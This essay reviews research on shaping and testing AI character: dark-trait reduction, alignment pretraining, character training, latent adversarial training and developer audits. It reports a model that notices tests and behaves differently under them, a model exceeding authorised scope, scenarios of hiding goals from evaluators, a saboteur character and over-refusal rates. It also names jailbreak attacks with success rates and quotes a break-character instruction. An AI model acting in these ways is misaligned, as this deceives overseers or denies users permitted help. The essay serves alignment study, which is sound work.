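Li and colleagues tried to lower the dark-trait scores of Llama 2 Chat 7B with direct preference optimization (DPO). They took the answers that the models in their study had given to the Big Five Inventory and kept 4,318 that they classed as positive, meaning more agreeable and less neurotic than the average person. GPT-3.5 then wrote a rejected answer for each one by reversing the choice, for example from "agree" to "disagree", and making up a reason. Training on these pairs lowered all three scores on the Short Dark Triad.

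| Trait | Before | After | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 3.31 | 2.16 | 2.96 |
| Narcissism | 3.36 | 2.52 | 2.97 |
| Psychopathy | 2.69 | 1.93 | 2.09 |

The model learned from one questionnaire and improved on another, so it did more than memorise answers. But on both questionnaires, the model rates its agreement with a statement on the same five-point scale and explains why. It may have learned what kind of answer to give to questions in that format. In one published example, the original model slightly agreed that it must get important people on its side "whatever it takes", because their support can be useful. The retrained model disagreed and gave a rather moralising reply to this statement about networking, saying that ethical principles should come first in all our actions.

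A stronger tendency to disagree with statements, whatever their content, could also explain part of the fall in scores. If it caused the whole 1.15-point drop in Machiavellianism, it would account for 0.64 points of the 0.76-point drop in psychopathy but only 0.38 points of the 0.84-point drop in narcissism. The effect would be smaller on those two scales because they include reversed items, on which disagreeing raises the score.

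Li and colleagues recommend further tests. The most useful one would give the retrained model the same trait instructions that raised Llama 2 Chat's psychopathy score on TRAIT from 21 to 72. If the retrained model's score still rose to 72, the training would have changed only its default answers.

### Changing what the base model reads about AI

Preference tuning happens after a model has already been trained on a great deal of text about how AI systems behave, much of it science fiction or warnings. *Alignment Pretraining* tests whether changing that text has a lasting effect. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each and varied what the text contained about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a keyword filter to remove documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the pretraining text. They trained others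 on ordinary text plus synthetic articles, textbook chapters and film plots in which AI systems behave well or badly when the stakes are high. The researchers either spread these synthetic documents throughout training, in which case they made up about 1% of the text, or added them only at the very end.

All the models then went through the supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning of the Olmo 3 recipe. The test consists of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from evaluators. The table shows the percentage of times the models chose the misaligned action in the 2,671 scenarios that had matching synthetic documents.

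| What the base model read about AI | Base model | Chat model, told it is an AI assistant | Chat model, told it is helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 41.0 | 33.5 |
| Almost nothing | 30.9 | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| Misaligned AIs, throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| Misaligned AIs, at the end | 73.5 | 47.5 | 42.6 |
| Aligned AIs, throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 |
| Aligned AIs, at the end | 0.9 | 14.4 | 9.4 |

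The base models' prompt also identified the model as an AI, so the fairest comparison is between the first two columns. By that comparison, post-training lowered the ordinary model's misalignment rate by less than four points. The researchers note that the safety examples in their post-training data mostly cover misuse and toxic content, not deception or the pursuit of power. Post-training shrank the difference between the two models trained on synthetic documents at the end from 73 points to 33, which is still large for models with identical post-training.

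Oddly, the model in the third row, whose training data included text about misaligned AIs throughout, ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target. It may also matter that the base model's 50.8% is no evidence of a misaligned tendency, since guessing would give 50%.

The synthetic documents also reduced misalignment in situations they didn't describe. On 1,503 questions with no matching documents, training on documents about aligned AIs throughout cut the base model's misalignment rate from 40% to 6%. After post-training, the rate was 39% without the documents and 10% with them. The researchers also rewrote out-of-copyright novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, to include a kind AI companion, but these reduced misalignment far less than documents about high-stakes decisions. The benefit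 may therefore depend on how closely the training text resembles the test. The synthetic documents also slightly lowered average performance on seven benchmarks, by two to four percentage points.

The appendices give results on TRAIT, with each question reworded as a person asking an AI for advice, such as whether to destroy someone's business as payback. According to the text, base models trained on writing about aligned AIs scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but a figure caption contradicts this, listing the lowest scores for a model trained on writing about misaligned AIs. Scores on the Big Five traits hardly differed.

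Post-training removed most of the personality differences that the pretraining data had caused. Telling the chat models that they were helpful, honest and harmless lowered all three dark traits further. Psychopathy remained somewhat higher in the models pretrained on ordinary text or text about misaligned AIs, but the researchers call this inconclusive.

The same post-training therefore removed most of the difference on one test but left a large difference on the other. A researcher who gave these chat models only a Dark Triad test might have concluded that their pretraining no longer mattered. One likely reason the results differ is that ordinary post-training data contains plenty of decent advice to people, which is what TRAIT measures, but few examples of an AI deciding whether to deceive its developers.

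The researchers also tested whether further training would undo the result. They fine-tuned the chat models on about 729 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, the sort of training a customer might do for ordinary reasons, and misalignment rates stayed near their post-training levels. But training on text about aligned AIs did not protect the models from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful data brings out bad traits.

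### Training a character step by step

Character training gives one assistant a particular personality, whereas the synthetic documents described AI systems in general. AI companies use it but don't publish the full details, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built a public version in *Open Character Training*. They trained each of three small chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to have 11 characters. These included a loving one, a sarcastic one, and a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice.

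The researchers first wrote a constitution for each character, a list of about ten first-person statements. One statement in the humorous character's constitution, for example, is that the character isn't afraid to tease gently. In the next stage, called distillation, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts given the constitution, and the small model answered the same prompts without it. The researchers then used DPO to train the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.

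In the last stage, introspection, the small model produced its own training data. It answered each of ten prompts about itself 1,000 times. One prompt asked for a long Wikipedia-style biography. A Llama trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The model also held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on all 12,000 transcripts then gave it details of the character that the constitution had left out.

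To find out what had changed, Maiya and colleagues avoided questionnaires. They told the model to adopt one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, without saying which it had picked, and a judge model worked out the choice from its reply to an ordinary request. From 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits, they calculated Elo ratings, which come from chess. In the standard formula, the chance of choosing trait A over trait B is

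P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R is a trait's rating. If "supportive" had a rating of 1,100 and "arrogant" one of 900, the model would choose to be supportive about 76% of the time.

Training for a loving character lowered the ratings of traits such as arrogance, even though the constitutions describe only the behaviour the researchers wanted. Training for the saboteur had roughly the opposite effect. The persona selection view would predict this, since evidence that a speaker is loving is also evidence that it isn't arrogant. Training for the loving character also made the three models more alike, raising the average rank correlation between their trait ratings from 0.44 to 0.87.

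The robustness test used 500 prompts and added an instruction to break character, which was worded in eight ways. One version told the model to ignore any role-play and respond in a way "that feels true to your real identity". A classifier then predicted the intended character from the reply. Models given a character only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering preserved the character much better than a system prompt in Llama and Gemma, but worked poorly in Qwen. Trained characters were the easiest to recognise on average, and adding introspection to distillation made them more durable.

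In a second test, the original chat model wrote the first reply in its usual manner, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. The classifier's F1 score (1 is perfect) measures how often the trained model returned to its character.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

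Steering had another weakness. A judge found the trained models' replies more coherent than steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons, and a steered sarcastic Llama ended up ranting in capital letters about vaccines. (The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also written the answers that the models learned to prefer, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge a risk of circularity.)

These results show that training changed the models' default character, which is what the researchers claim. They are weaker evidence that the models resist bad traits. When told to be true to its real identity, a prompted model has to stop playing its assigned character, but a trained model can comply by behaving as before. The instruction also doesn't include a request for cruelty. To test suppression, a researcher could tell the loving model to be cruel and see whether its cruelty score rises less than the original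 chat model's.

The scores are also averages over all 11 characters, including the saboteur, so whatever makes a kind character durable probably makes a malicious one durable too. Much of the change is in style. When asked where to buy steroids, Llama refused before training. After training, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions also avoided giving a source, but each answered in its own style.

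### Training against attacks on the character

Latent adversarial training deals with resistance more directly, by attacking the model during training. "Latent" refers to the model's internal activations. An algorithm searches for a small change to the activations that makes the model give the wrong answer, and training then adjusts the weights until the model gives the right answer despite the change. Formally, it looks for weights θ that solve

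min_θ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ; f(x) + δ, y)

where f(x) is the activation produced by the input x, δ is the attack, ε is its largest permitted size, and the loss L is −ln of the probability of the right answer y. Suppose a model rejects the statement "I insult people" with probability 0.98, a loss of 0.02. The attack lowers the probability to 0.30 and raises the loss to 1.20. Training might then bring the probability under attack back up to 0.90, a loss of 0.11. Adding a persona vector is also a change to the activations, so this training might in principle make a model harder to steer.

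The usual version trains on thousands of harmful requests, with refusals as the right answers. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 66 undesirable statements from the same public pool of questionnaire items as the IPIP-NEO. The statements concern agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and the right answer is always "I do not agree with this statement". An earlier paper on the method, *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), used 45 positive and 21 negative statements. Merzouk and colleagues found that using only negative statements did less damage to the model's general abilities than the mix.

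The tests used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, which the models received both directly and through five kinds of jailbreak, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. After 30 training steps, nearly every attack on Qwen3-8B had a success rate close to zero. Mistral 7B, which started with much weaker safety training, improved a great deal after only eight steps.

| Attack on Mistral 7B | Success before | Success after |
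|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 79% | 33% |
| GCG | 78% | 3% |
| AutoDAN | 81% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 74% | 1% |
| PAIR | 73% | 25% |
| TAP | 68% | 17% |

PAIR and TAP, which rephrase a request in ordinary language, kept more of their effectiveness than attacks such as GCG, which optimise strings of text.

A model trained to say "I do not agree" might refuse more requests of every kind. To check, Merzouk and colleagues gave Qwen 1,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The original model refused 53% of them, the model trained on personality statements refused 66%, and a model trained in the usual way on harmful requests refused 99%. The researchers reasonably conclude that refusing everything can't explain their result. But training on personality statements still cut the share of harmless requests that Qwen answered by more than a quarter, from 47% to 34%.

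A low attack success rate alone can't show that a model has a better character, because a model trained to call itself nasty can reach one too. Their control experiments included models trained on reversed answers, which agreed that they insult people and denied that they love to help. Attacks on these models eventually failed, as did attacks on models trained on shuffled answers or on statements about art and sociability. The control models lost much more of their general ability, so they may have resisted attacks partly because they had become worse at answering anything.

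None of these tests measures a personality trait after training. HarmBench measures whether a model will help with harmful requests, such as making drugs, but a callous model could refuse them and a kind one could be tricked into helping. Running TRAIT on the trained models, with and without an instruction to be psychopathic, would show whether the method makes the traits themselves harder to bring out. The models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

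Activation capping addresses the same problem while a model is answering, and inoculation prompting addresses it during the fine-tuning that might corrupt the model. Nobody has compared all these methods on a single dark-trait test.

### What developers train for and how they test it

Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it says plays a crucial role in training. In the preface, which the blog post *Claude's Constitution; Anthropic, January 21, 2026* (2026) reproduces, the company concedes that Claude may not always live up to these ideals and promises to report such gaps, for example in the system cards that accompany new models. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which Maiya and colleagues describe as a list of desired traits that the company trains its models to follow.

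Anthropic's main test is an automated audit. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of one of the company's system cards, an investigator model runs about 2,300 simulated sessions with the tested model. The investigator can write the system prompt, the user's messages, and the start of the tested model's replies. A judge model then scores the behaviour on about 30 scales, some of which concern character. *Constitutional Adherence*, from the same unofficial source, describes a related test with scores from −3 to +3. Its scenarios make the model choose between following the constitution and doing what any generally well-behaved model would do.

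Such an audit comes closer to measuring robustness than a questionnaire does, because the investigator can try to bring out bad behaviour. But an average score can hide a rare failure. A model that scored +2 in 99 sessions and −3 in one would average 1.95.

In the system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, Anthropic reports its best overall audit results up to then and particularly high adherence to the constitution. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model followed the constitution better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, and was markedly less sycophantic, though it gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralising. Sonnet 5 was also slightly easier to lead astray with a harmful system prompt or by writing the start of its reply. So a model's usual character can improve while its resistance to prompts that work against that character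 gets a little worse.

Developers can also respond to a bad result by not releasing the model. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

All these audits depend on the model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. Sonnet 5 wrote much more often than earlier models that it might be in a test, and its internal activity appears to differ quite clearly between tests and real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour, but considers the trend worth watching. If those effects grew, a good audit score could partly reflect how the model presents itself when tested, as a questionnaire score can.
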